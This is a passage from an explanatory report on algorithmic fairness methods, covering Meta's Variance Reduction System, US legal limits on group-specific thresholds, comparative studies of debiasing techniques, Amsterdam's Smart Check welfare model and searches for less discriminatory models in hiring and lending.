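| 6 | A, 0.82 | B, 0.78 |
| 7 | A, 0.79 | A, 0.82 |
| 8 | B, 0.78 | A, 0.79 |
| 9 | B, 0.74 | B, 0.74 |
| 10 | A, 0.73 | A, 0.73 |

If recruiters interview six people, group B now gets two interviews instead of one, and the applicant from group A who scored 0.82 loses the interview. The order within each group doesn't change. The result depends heavily on the target. Group B has 23% of the qualified applicants, and the original list would already comply if the target were that share instead of a third.

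### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta has used re-ranking on a very large scale for housing advertisements. In June 2022 the US government sued the company, alleging that its algorithms discriminated in choosing which Facebook users saw these advertisements. The court approved a settlement six days later, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

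VRS compares the people who see an advertisement with its eligible audience, the users who match the advertiser's targeting. It counts impressions, each of which is one showing of an advertisement to one user. Suppose women receive 50% of all advertising impressions in the eligible audience but 60% of the impressions for one housing advertisement. The "variance" (unrelated to variance in statistics) is then 10%, because a tenth of the housing advertisement's impressions would have to move from women to men for the shares to match. The target is close to demographic parity within the eligible audience.

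Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta's system corrects delivery while an advertisement is running:

1. When a user is about to see an advertisement, the candidates compete in an auction. Each one's total is the advertiser's bid plus a value for quality.
2. For a housing advertisement, a trained controller receives a numerical summary of the user's activity and a record of which groups have had too few impressions so far.
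3. If the controller predicts that showing the advertisement to this user would reduce the variance, VRS multiplies the bid by a fixed factor. The factor is large enough to put the advertisement first about 40% of the time. Otherwise VRS leaves the bid alone or, in another version, lowers it.
4. After each batch of impressions, VRS updates its counts for each group, with random noise added to protect privacy.

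VRS has separate controllers for gender and race, and it does not raise the bid if their outputs conflict. Users state their gender, but Meta infers race with BISG. In a two-week test, the version that could raise or lower bids reduced the share of housing advertisements with a variance above 10%. That share fell by 76% for gender and 54% for race, compared with 54% and 30% for the version that could only raise bids.

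In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for the share of housing advertisements that must stay within a given variance. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for January to April 2024. These are the figures for advertisements with at least 300 impressions:

| Measure | Target | Achieved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, variance of at most 10% | 90.2% | 94.2% |
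| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 84.2% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 81.4% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 59.5% |

Meta also met the slightly higher targets for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions. But Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays, worked from totals that Meta supplied. Its figures matched Meta's exactly, which confirms the arithmetic but not the underlying counts. Using synthetic data, Guidehouse also found that the results are sensitive to the BISG probability Meta requires before assigning someone a race.

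Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system without Meta's help in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements and declared one in each pair to be a housing advertisement, which turns VRS on. None of the advertisements was about housing, because running a housing advertisement undeclared would break Meta's rules. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it.

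The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average delivery of the VRS advertisements themselves, which makes the variance with VRS look small. The shift in delivery is clear even without that estimate. An advertisement for a hair product went to an audience that was 60–65% Black without VRS and 43–44% Black with it.

VRS also reduced the number of people an advertisement reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair product, VRS narrowed the gap while showing the advertisement less often to both groups. When Imana and colleagues split the advertising budget instead, they reached more people in every group at a lower cost than with VRS. Meta had voluntarily adopted VRS for employment and credit advertisements, without published targets. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair product to be an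 employment or credit advertisement, 55–60% of the audience was Black, close to the result without VRS. That comparison covers one advertisement and three audiences.

The settlement's terms also have gaps. Showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as equal delivery. The targets count advertisements rather than impressions, so Meta could meet them while leaving the biggest campaigns uncorrected, although Imana and colleagues have no evidence that it did. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions.

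The U.S. Department of Justice said court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept VRS running since then. ConductAtlas, which tracks platforms' terms, recorded on 9 July 2026 that Meta still required advertisers to declare housing, employment and financial ads. But that declaration also restricts targeting, so Meta could have kept the rule even if it had stopped using VRS.

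### Are group-specific thresholds legal?

With thresholds of 0.50 for group A and 0.37 for group B, the employer rejects a group A applicant who scores 0.45 but interviews a group B applicant with the same score. If the groups are races or sexes, the employer has used a protected characteristic in the decision itself, which is the main objection to this method. In the US, Title VII has since 1991 prohibited employers from adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to "race norming", in which public employment services ranked job seekers against others of their own race.

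The rejected applicant from group A would have a strong claim. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group need no more evidence than anyone else to bring a discrimination case. Justifying the lower threshold by the impact ratio alone is also risky under *Ricci*, the New Haven firefighters' case.

An employer could argue that a model that reads applications is not a "test", but this argument is weak if the model's score decides who gets an interview. The employer could also argue that the 1991 statute preserves affirmative action that is otherwise lawful, and cite Supreme Court decisions from 1979 and 1987 that allowed voluntary affirmative action in jobs with a conspicuous imbalance. But neither case involved different cut-offs on a test, and both are less secure to rely on since the Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious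 college admissions.

Two thresholds could be defended as treating equally promising applicants alike if people in group B who score 0.37 were qualified as often as people in group A who score 0.50. The statute makes no exception for this, and the screening model doesn't meet the condition. Of the 35 people whom the lower threshold adds, 15 (43%) are qualified, while an applicant from group A needs a 50% chance of being qualified. Hardt and colleagues accept that their method can amount to "predictive affirmative action", but defend it on the grounds that the decision maker, rather than the protected group, should bear the burden of uncertain predictions.

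VRS tries to avoid the problem by never giving its controller a user's race or gender. But training rewards the controller for raising bids when the user belongs to an under-served group, so it learns to infer group membership from the user's activity. A critic could call this a group-specific adjustment by proxy. Meta could answer that the adjustment only offsets a skew that its own delivery algorithms create. The U.S. Department of Justice accused Meta of disparate treatment for designing algorithms that relied on protected characteristics, then accepted a remedy that measures and acts on those characteristics. The case settled without a ruling on whether such a remedy is lawful.

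A US employer should not use different thresholds by race or sex for a screening score. US lenders face a similar restriction under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a bank could not put the credit score experiment into practice. The ROC curves still show how much accuracy would be lost by closing a gap. *Ricci* lets an employer consider how to design a test that is fair to everyone before using it, so changing the features or the training is safer than changing the cut-offs afterwards.

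### What goes wrong in use

Even where the law allows different thresholds for each group, the software must know a new applicant's group to apply the right one. Suppose 60% of group B's qualified applicants state their group and the rest face the standard threshold of 0.50. If those who state their group are otherwise like those who don't, the group's true positive rate is 0.76 instead of 0.80. Applicants from group A can also get the lower threshold by claiming to belong to group B. Software that infers applicants' groups will give some of them the wrong threshold too.

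Scores also drift. If the vendor updates the model and group B's scores fall by 0.13, a threshold of 0.37 selects the same people that 0.50 selected before, and the original gap returns. VRS can react within hours because Meta knows immediately who saw an advertisement. An employer that uses equal opportunity has to wait until assessors have graded the new applications. It should recalculate its thresholds after every model update.

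Recruiters can undo the correction without meaning to. If they see the raw scores, they may reject people from group B who scored below 0.50, because those look like the weakest candidates on the list. If they reject 12 of the 15 additional qualified people, the group's true positive rate falls to 0.72. The employer can hide the scores from recruiters, but it also needs to measure the rates again after recruiters decide.

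## How well the techniques work in comparisons and in the field

Hundreds of papers propose ways to reduce gaps between groups, and many report that their method beats older ones. These results are hard to compare because the papers differ in their data, their starting models and the size of the gap they allow. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) ran a large comparison on equal terms and found that the simplest method, setting a separate threshold for each group, did at least as well as every other method they tested.

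### Thresholds against the other methods

Cruz and Hardt trained more than 11,000 models across 11 test scenarios. The five main scenarios use data from a 2018 US census survey to predict outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance coverage. Each of these five datasets covers 0.6 to 2.3 million people, and Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models on each. Some models used ordinary learning methods, and others added one of five fairness methods that change the data or the training.

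They then took the most accurate model for each dataset, gave every racial group its own threshold, and varied how large a gap in error rates they allowed. For every gap size, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as any other, within the margin of error.

Earlier comparisons had often favoured newer methods over setting thresholds, for two reasons. The usual software for setting thresholds enforces exactly equal error rates, while the newer methods keep some accuracy by allowing a gap. The newer methods also often started from a better model. Cruz and Hardt removed the first problem by allowing a tolerance in error rates when setting thresholds, and the second with a step they call unprocessing.

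Suppose a vendor offers the employer a screening model trained with a fairness constraint. It makes 250 errors on the 1,500 applicants, with a gap in true positive rates of 0.05. The employer's own model with adjusted thresholds makes 260 errors with no gap, so the two are hard to compare. To unprocess the vendor's model, an analyst keeps its scores and picks the threshold for each group that gives the fewest errors, ignoring fairness. If this gives 235 errors, against 255 for the employer's unadjusted model, the vendor's scores are better. The analyst then adjusts the thresholds on the vendor's scores until the gap is 0.05 again. If that gives 246 errors, training with the constraint worked no better than adjusting the thresholds.

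The result is plausible because Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that adjusting a score close to the best possible one gives nearly the best possible decisions. On tables of records, gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, probably comes close to the best possible score. On each of the five datasets, the most accurate model used gradient boosting. Hardt helped invent the winning method, which is a reason for some caution, but the code and detailed results are public.

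The other fairness methods can still be useful. On three of the five datasets, a fairness method produced the most accurate model, so an analyst looking for accurate scores should include such methods. Their advantage may come partly from extra computation, since the reductions method took about ten times as long as ordinary gradient boosting.

Cruz and Hardt tested only equalized odds, and only on tabular data. Woodworth and colleagues had earlier constructed cases in which adjusting thresholds is not the best approach, and such cases might matter more for images or text. The bigger limitation for a US employer is that it can't legally set different thresholds by race or sex, so the ranking of the other methods is more useful to it. Among those, the reductions method and FairGBM, a form of gradient boosting with fairness constraints, gave the best trade-offs. The two methods that change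 the data did poorly, though neither was reweighing.

In a later study, *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), post-processing did slightly worse than a method that corrects correlations in the training data, but the study tested a cruder form of post-processing than the one Cruz and Hardt recommend. The task was to predict income from census records, with race as the protected characteristic. Post-processing had an accuracy of 84.1% and a gap in true positive rates of 0.046, compared with 84.7% and 0.040 for the other method. The version tested changes the model's finished decisions, so it can't distinguish a rejected applicant who scored 0.49 from one who scored 0.05. The figures also average four kinds of model, none of which is gradient boosting.

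### Who gains and who loses

A gap can shrink because the disadvantaged group does better, because the advantaged group does worse, or both. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, measured which of these happens. They tested eight methods, including reweighing, adversarial debiasing and post-processing, on 44 prediction tasks from five datasets. Of these tasks, 32 involve one protected characteristic, which gives 256 combinations of method and task:

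| | Selection rate rose | No significant change | Selection rate fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advantaged group | 7% | 41% | 52% |
| Disadvantaged group | 64% | 33% | 3% |

The gains and losses in this trade-off vary by method and don't cancel exactly, although Chen and colleagues call it zero-sum. On average, reweighing lowered the advantaged group's selection rate by 4.3 percentage points and raised the other group's by 3.6. Post-processing lowered the advantaged group's rate by 2.4 points and raised the other group's by 4.4. Adversarial debiasing lowered the advantaged group's rate by 2.6 points and raised the other group's by only 0.6. An employer should therefore look at each group's rates before and after a correction, as well as the gap between them.

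Studies of images and text had found a worse outcome, known as levelling down. According to Chen and colleagues, Zietlow and colleagues found that fairness methods for images reduced performance for every group, and most for the group that had started ahead. Maheshwari and colleagues found that such methods harmed the best-off group without helping the worst-off.

Part of the contrast may come from what the studies count as a benefit. In the screening example, lowering group B's threshold to 0.37 gives 35 more of its members an interview but reduces the model's accuracy for the group from 85% to 84%. Whether group B benefits therefore depends on whether a study measures interviews or accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the disadvantaged group's false positive rate rose in 61% of cases, so some of the extra selections went to unqualified people.

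The researchers also tried to avoid the trade-off by applying the strongest of the eight methods, MirrorFair, only to the disadvantaged group. MirrorFair trains a second model on a copy of the data in which the protected characteristic is reversed, then combines the two models' predictions. The advantaged group kept its original decisions. Overall accuracy was about the same as when MirrorFair was applied to everyone, and the overall selection rate was 0.01 higher on average.

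For the screening model, that would mean 15 more interviews. This can work if the employer can add them, but if the number of interviews is fixed, someone has to lose one. The approach also treats people differently according to their group, which raises the same legal problem as separate thresholds. Chen and colleagues present it as a preliminary test. They pursued it because people may resist a fairness policy if they believe it will make their own group worse off, even when they favour equality in general.

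### Language models that read tables

Some engineers now use a language model instead of a conventional classifier. They usually turn each record into a sentence, add a few labelled examples, and prompt the model for a prediction. Li and colleagues compared eight of these prompting methods with eight conventional fairness methods on six prediction tasks covering income, reoffending and credit default. Their main language model was GPT-4o-mini, from 2024.

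The conventional methods did better overall. Their gaps were 48% to 60% smaller, depending on the fairness measure, and their accuracy was 11% higher in relative terms. But nearly three-quarters of the difference in true positive rate gaps comes from one task, predicting reoffending with race as the protected characteristic. Here a true positive is a correct prediction that someone will not reoffend. Given no examples, GPT-4o-mini had true positive rates for the two racial groups that were 78 percentage points apart, compared with 24 for conventional models without correction. Without that task, the conventional methods' gaps in true positive rates are only about 35% smaller.

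Li and colleagues repeated the income test with four stronger models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The conventional methods were still better on average, though the best prompting came close. When sex was the protected characteristic, GPT-5 given carefully chosen examples had an accuracy of 82.7% and a true positive rate gap of 0.074. The conventional methods averaged 83.4% and 0.093, and the best of them reached 84.5% and 0.028. All five language models are older than the leading models of late 2026, which might do better.

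Fine-tuning a language model on all the past records, instead of showing it 16 examples, closed most of the difference. The researchers tried this on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. Compared with the conventional methods, the fine-tuned models gave significantly better predictions in 9 of 24 comparisons but did not give significantly smaller gaps in any of 18. Fine-tuning took about an hour and cost about $8 for each task and training method. An employer with a table of past applicants therefore has little reason to replace a conventional classifier with one of these models.

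Prompting looked fairer in earlier studies partly because they used artificially balanced test sets, with equal numbers from each group and equal numbers of positive and negative cases. In the screening example, if half of each group in the test set were qualified, the same model would select 0.48 of group A and 0.39 of group B. The gap in selection rates would fall from 0.21 to 0.09 without any change to the model.

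When Li and colleagues moved from balanced to natural test sets, the gap in selection rates more than doubled. The gap in true positive rates also rose, by 50%, but this finding is weaker. Balancing shouldn't affect true positive rates, because they are calculated only among people who truly have the favourable outcome. The gap in these rates rose from 0.08 to 0.16 for race but fell slightly for sex. Each test set had only 512 people, so the natural ones contained few high earners from the smaller racial group, and much of the rise could be noise.

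### The trouble with the usual datasets

Chen et al. and Li et al. rely partly on old datasets that Cruz and Hardt avoided. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS because other researchers had found measurement bias and label leakage (the inputs reveal part of the answer). They also left out German Credit, which has only 1,000 records, from 1973 to 1975. The way its data were encoded makes it impossible to recover applicants' sex accurately, yet Chen et al. use sex as one of the protected characteristics in that dataset.

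Small datasets also make results look more certain than they are. Chen and colleagues split each dataset at random 20 times and test whether the results differ significantly with and without a fairness method. Splitting the same 1,000 people repeatedly shows how much a result depends on the split, but not how much it would change with 1,000 other people. Oldfield and colleagues warn that even small choices in preparing the data, such as how to handle outliers, can noticeably change the outcome.

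None of the three comparisons uses actual hiring decisions. They also test models on people from the same dataset as the training records, while a model in use judges people who apply later. A welfare office in Amsterdam found that this difference can matter a lot.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Investigations can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, and in more than half of them the investigators found nothing wrong. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias than its caseworkers showed. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. The city could not share individual records under European data protection law, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and gave them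 the totals.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and measured its fairness by the share of each group's applicants whom it wrongly flagged. This measure is practical because the city only needs to know the truth about the people the model flagged.

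The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it. Among people who did not warrant investigation, the gap was wider, with 43.9% of non-Dutch applicants flagged and 25.9% of Dutch ones. But the model's flags were wrong less often for non-Dutch applicants (33.3%) than for Dutch ones (39.6%). The model was therefore biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first two measures and against Dutch applicants by the third.

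The city corrected the training data with reweighing. Among past cases that warranted investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for cases that did not. This worked in testing, but a different pattern appeared in the 2023 pilot, when the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications:

| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
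| --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, 2022 test | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, test | About equal | Men, about as before |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Reweighing also widened an existing gap between full-time parents and others, with the parents already more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city had not checked for this effect. Before the pilot, it had stated in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, that the model treated groups more equally than city staff did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

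The pilot also flagged too many people, which a higher threshold could have fixed. More than half of the training cases warranted investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. In a population where half the cases warrant investigation, that score means a 56% probability that a case does. If only 7% did, and applicants otherwise resembled the training cases, the same score would mean a probability of about 9%.

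The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, and the city admitted that its labels were partly subjective. Chance may also have played a part. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants. If it treated the sexes alike, their rates of wrongful flags would still differ by 22% or more about 10% of the time.

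Accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased and that the model was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' figures are weakened by the city's failure to fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran the tests. The pilot did not establish whether the model was fair or discriminatory.

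That led Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, to end the project in November 2023, because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination. The team had wanted about another year to improve the model. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes the MIT Technology Review article, puts the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

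A council of benefit recipients and their advocates had called for an end to the project in March 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The system remained biased after the city stopped the model, because the city went back to caseworkers who, according to its own analysis, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. The city would have had better evidence for choosing between the model and the caseworkers if it had run them side by side for longer, without letting the model affect anyone.

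### Choosing a technique

Developers often choose a technique without this kind of evidence. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examined 204 public code repositories that use fairness software. Methods that intervene in training were the most common type of correction, and users often did not know how to check the results. The table gives a reasonable starting point for each situation and the most important check.

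| Situation | Suitable technique | Main check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The law allows different thresholds, the software knows each person's group, and the labels are good | The most accurate model available, with a threshold for each group and a small tolerance | Error rates after every model update |
| The decision can't use group membership, as with race or sex in US hiring | The reductions method or another constraint during training | Actual rates among people who were not in the training data |
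| Past prejudice explains the difference in labels | New labels from independent assessors, or reweighing if that is impossible | Evidence that prejudice, and not a real difference, explains the gap |
| A vendor controls the model and the law rules out different thresholds | A contract that requires the vendor to retrain to a stated tolerance | The employer's own measurements on its own applicants |
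| The number of places is fixed | Any lawful method above | How many people in each group gain or lose a place |
| The model reads images or text | More data on the worst-served group, then a constraint during training | Whether any group does better, or all do worse |
| A language model makes predictions from a table | A conventional classifier with one of the methods above | A test set with the same mix of people as in real use |
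| Future applicants may differ from past ones | A trial in which staff decide and the model only records its scores | The model's errors compared with the staff's, for each group |

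## Searching for an equally accurate model with smaller disparities

The specification for the screening model requires a search for a less discriminatory algorithm when the impact ratio falls below 0.8. The employer trains many models, discards those that are not accurate enough, and picks the remaining model with the smallest disparity. The employer then applies the same model and threshold to every applicant, which avoids the legal problem of group-specific thresholds.

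### Why equally accurate models can differ

Two models can be equally accurate but make errors that affect different people. The screening model makes 255 errors on 1,500 applicants. Suppose a second model selects 20 qualified applicants from group B that the first rejected, and rejects 20 qualified applicants from group A that the first selected. It also makes 255 errors, but it selects 460 people from group A and 155 from group B, so the impact ratio rises from 0.56 to 0.67.

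Equally accurate models can select different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. It arises because the training data rarely determine which model is best. An applicant's years of experience and past job titles carry overlapping information, so a model can rely more on either one and be equally accurate overall. Many applicants also score close to the selection threshold, and small changes in the model's weights move them across it. Even a new random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, can change who gets selected.

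In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) retrained standard models thousands of times on samples of 3,000 records, changing only the random parts of the procedure. The highest and lowest gaps in selection rates often differed by about 20%, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%.

Those are the extremes of 5,000 models, and an ordinary search gains less. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) simulated retraining a model 100 times and keeping the version with the smallest gap. On new data from an income dataset, the selected model's gap was 0.045 smaller than the candidates' average for decision trees, but only 0.010 smaller for random forests, which combine many trees. On the small German Credit dataset, the search produced no significant reduction.

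### What the law asks for

The search matters legally because the third step of a US disparate impact case depends on whether an equally effective alternative with less impact exists. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) reports that courts rarely reach this step, so there is little case law on how close to equally effective an alternative must be. Federal guidance has also changed. According to Hays and colleagues, the US housing department wrote in 2020 that firms need not accept materially greater costs, but wrote in 2023 that some added cost does not rule out an alternative.

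The person complaining also has to prove that the alternative exists, usually without the employer's data, model or computing power. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose training as few as seven small models and extrapolating from them to estimate the best trade-off between accuracy and disparity that a large model could achieve. The employer would still have to hand over a sample of its training data, and Cen and colleagues have tried the method only on synthetic data.

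Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that an equally accurate model with less disparity almost always exists, and that employers, lenders and landlords should have a legal duty to look for it before using a model with a disparate impact. This would shift the burden to the organisations that use the models, which are much better placed to search than a rejected applicant because developers already compare many versions of a model. No court had addressed such a duty when they wrote.

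### How to run a search

The employer should fix its rules before it sees any results, so the order of the steps matters:

1. Choose the performance measure, the tolerance and the exact way to calculate the impact ratio.
2. Divide past applicants into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidates, and a test set for the final check.
3. Train candidates with different features, random seeds, objectives (such as a constraint on the gap) and hyperparameters, which are settings such as the maximum depth of a decision tree.
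4. On the validation set, discard candidates outside the tolerance and rank the others by impact ratio.
5. Measure the winner once on the test set and compare it with the current model there.
6. Record every candidate, its results and the reason for the choice.

The first step includes the impact ratio because evaluation choices alone can greatly change the same model's fairness results (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024). One such choice is whether to count the people rejected by the knock-out question.

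The tolerance is the most performance the employer will give up. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a paper on US consumer protection law, lists three tolerances that lenders use. The alternative model's performance may have to be within one or two percentage points of the current model's, inside the confidence interval for the current model's performance, or better than that of an earlier version of the lender's model. The confidence interval is a poor choice because a lender with less data has a wider interval and can justify a larger drop in performance.

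A larger tolerance gives the employer many more models to choose from. But *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) proves that with enough data and a small tolerance, the average model within the tolerance loses as much accuracy as the tolerance allows. The proof covers every possible set of decisions, including many no training procedure would produce. Even so, an employer should set the tolerance at the largest loss it would accept and expect to incur that loss.

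### How a small validation set exaggerates the gain

Suppose the employer trains 40 candidate models on earlier hiring rounds. Its validation set has 200 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and the 1,500 applicants in the screening example are the test set. The table shows the current model and five of the candidate models. In practice, the employer would calculate the last column only for the current model and the model it selects.

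| What changed | Accuracy, validation | Selected, group A | Selected, group B | Impact ratio, validation | Impact ratio, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (current model) | 0.83 | 96 | 27 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| New random seed | 0.83 | 94 | 31 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Employment gaps removed | 0.83 | 92 | 32 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Work-sample score added | 0.84 | 95 | 34 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Shallower decision trees | 0.82 | 90 | 36 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
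| Penalty on the gap | 0.79 | 88 | 40 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The model with the penalty has the highest impact ratio, but its accuracy is below the limit of 0.82. Of the other models, the one with shallower trees looks best on the validation set, where it raises the ratio from 0.56 to 0.80 and just meets the four-fifths rule. Its ratio on the test set is only 0.62, so three-quarters of the apparent gain was luck. The validation set is so small that each extra selection from group B adds about 0.02 to the ratio, and a few of the 40 candidate models will by chance select several more people from that group than they would in the long run.

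The work-sample model would have been the better choice. If the employer discovers this by checking every candidate model on the test set, it needs fresh data to confirm the result. A larger validation set makes choosing the wrong model less likely. It also makes the accuracy limit meaningful, because one percentage point of 300 applicants is only three people.

A developer can also exploit this luck deliberately by training models until one happens to look fair on the available data. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) names this problem and recommends policies to prevent it. In *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths” Rule*, Raghavan and Kim warn that using such a rule as a development target encourages gaming, because the rule was meant for judging a practice afterwards.

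### When to stop

Critics of a duty to search object that it would never end, since the next model might always be better. Hays and colleagues answer with a stopping rule. After training t models, the employer calculates

p = 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

Here p is an upper limit on the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, and δ is the probability that this limit fails. Multiplying p by the smallest gap found so far gives an upper limit on the average improvement from one more model. The second limit is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that any better model would have no gap.

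With δ = 0.05 and a smallest gap in selection rates of 0.15, the limit is 0.017 after 61 models and 0.0015 after 1,001. The employer stops training models once the limit is too small to justify the cost of another one. In the experiments, the actual gains fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models. Larger datasets would probably make models vary less and cost more to train.

The rule applies to one fixed way of generating candidate models. If the employer varies only the random seed, a low limit does not show whether adding a work-sample score would help.

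### Theoretical limits

Laufer and colleagues prove that when base rates differ, accuracy requires a disparity in selection rates only for models that are already very accurate. In the screening example, the threshold is 100 errors, or 93% accuracy. The current model makes 255 errors, so some set of decisions would equalize selection rates without adding errors. But constructing that set requires knowing who was qualified, and a model that uses only the applications may never come close to it. The theorem refutes an employer's defense that no equally accurate alternative could exist, but it doesn't show that anyone could find one. The statement that a less discriminatory algorithm "almost always" exists doesn't show this either.

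Another defence is that the search is too hard. Finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. However, Laufer and colleagues show that a firm with full information about the population can efficiently get as close to the best model as it likes. If the law requires only a significant improvement, this defence is weak too.

They also show why good measurements on existing data can't be enough. A rule that selected exactly the qualified people in the employer's old data and everyone in the new data would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap on the new data, but it would be useless. They therefore propose that a court ask how a model could reasonably be expected to perform on new people. To decide whether the employer did something wrong, the court should use the data the employer had before deployment. Otherwise a claimant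 could train many models and present the one that happened to do best on later applicants.

Even a firm that searches in good faith often rejects the model that turns out to be fairest. In the random forest test on income data, the chosen model had the smallest gap on new data of the 100 models in only 37% of runs. On German Credit it did so in about 1% of runs, no better than picking at random. Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be a mistake to punish firms for having considered and rejected a better model. Such punishment would also give firms a reason not to keep records.

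Gillis and colleagues replace random retraining with an exact search over linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off. A solver finds the linear model with the smallest gap in false negative rates, subject to limits on the overall false negative and false positive rates. It can also prove that no other linear model does better, but the proof applies only to that dataset and those features. In 14 of 18 audits across three datasets, the solver found a model that was provably the best.

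The gains were less reliable on new data. With German Credit, the search fit a model with 56 features to only about 200 records. In the main test, the gap shrank by 12.3 percentage points on those records but by 2.2 points on the test set. The paper reports that gains held up in 15 of 18 cases, judging only by the disparity. By its figures, at most three of the 18 alternatives also stayed within their performance limits on the test data. Some of the breaches are small enough to be noise. But in the German Credit example, the alternative approved 62% of the people who would default, compared with 34% for the original model, so a lender would not accept it as equally effective.

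### How US lenders search

Lenders have the longest experience with such work, because US laws have banned discrimination in all kinds of credit since the 1970s. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators from dozens of organisations. All interviewees at lenders subject to these laws described a dedicated fair lending unit, but methods varied so much that one engineer doubted having seen two institutions do this work in exactly the same way.

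Lenders usually start by rating each model's risk. Models that directly affect customers, such as those that approve or price loans, get the most thorough testing. Staff then review the features for protected characteristics, close proxies, and anything without an intuitive link to creditworthiness. They often sort features into green (acceptable), yellow (needs more analysis) and red (banned) lists.

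Lenders also test their riskiest models for disparate impact, often using BISG to infer race. They choose their own measures and cut-offs. One lender compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and considered the model low-risk if it did not widen the gap between groups. This makes the historical gap the standard, whatever caused it.

If the test finds a disparity, many lenders look for a less discriminatory algorithm. Most interviewees described "drop-one" analysis as the main method. The analyst retrains the model without each feature in turn and checks the results. This is simple but weak, because the remaining features can often make up for the missing one. Several interviewees said it no longer works for complex models. A few firms instead train thousands of candidates and choose the fairest one within 1–2% of the original model's performance.

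A lender may find a good alternative and still not use it. Fair lending staff give advice, but business executives can reject it and accept the legal risk. Some lenders tolerate no loss of performance, and one interviewee had heard modellers argue that a difference of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% as conditions change before they retrain it. A lender that accepts such losses for convenience will find it hard to argue that avoiding a smaller loss is a business necessity.

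Interviewees said regulators' examinations motivated this work more than lawsuits did. Examiners routinely inspect lenders without waiting for a complaint, and they have expected documented searches. Employers face no comparable pressure because the EEOC acts almost entirely on complaints. Examinations also influence what lenders leave out. Lenders mostly tested for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that. Some put more effort into documenting justifications for disparities than into reducing them, and one lawyer's bank often skipped testing common types of model because it was confident it could defend them.

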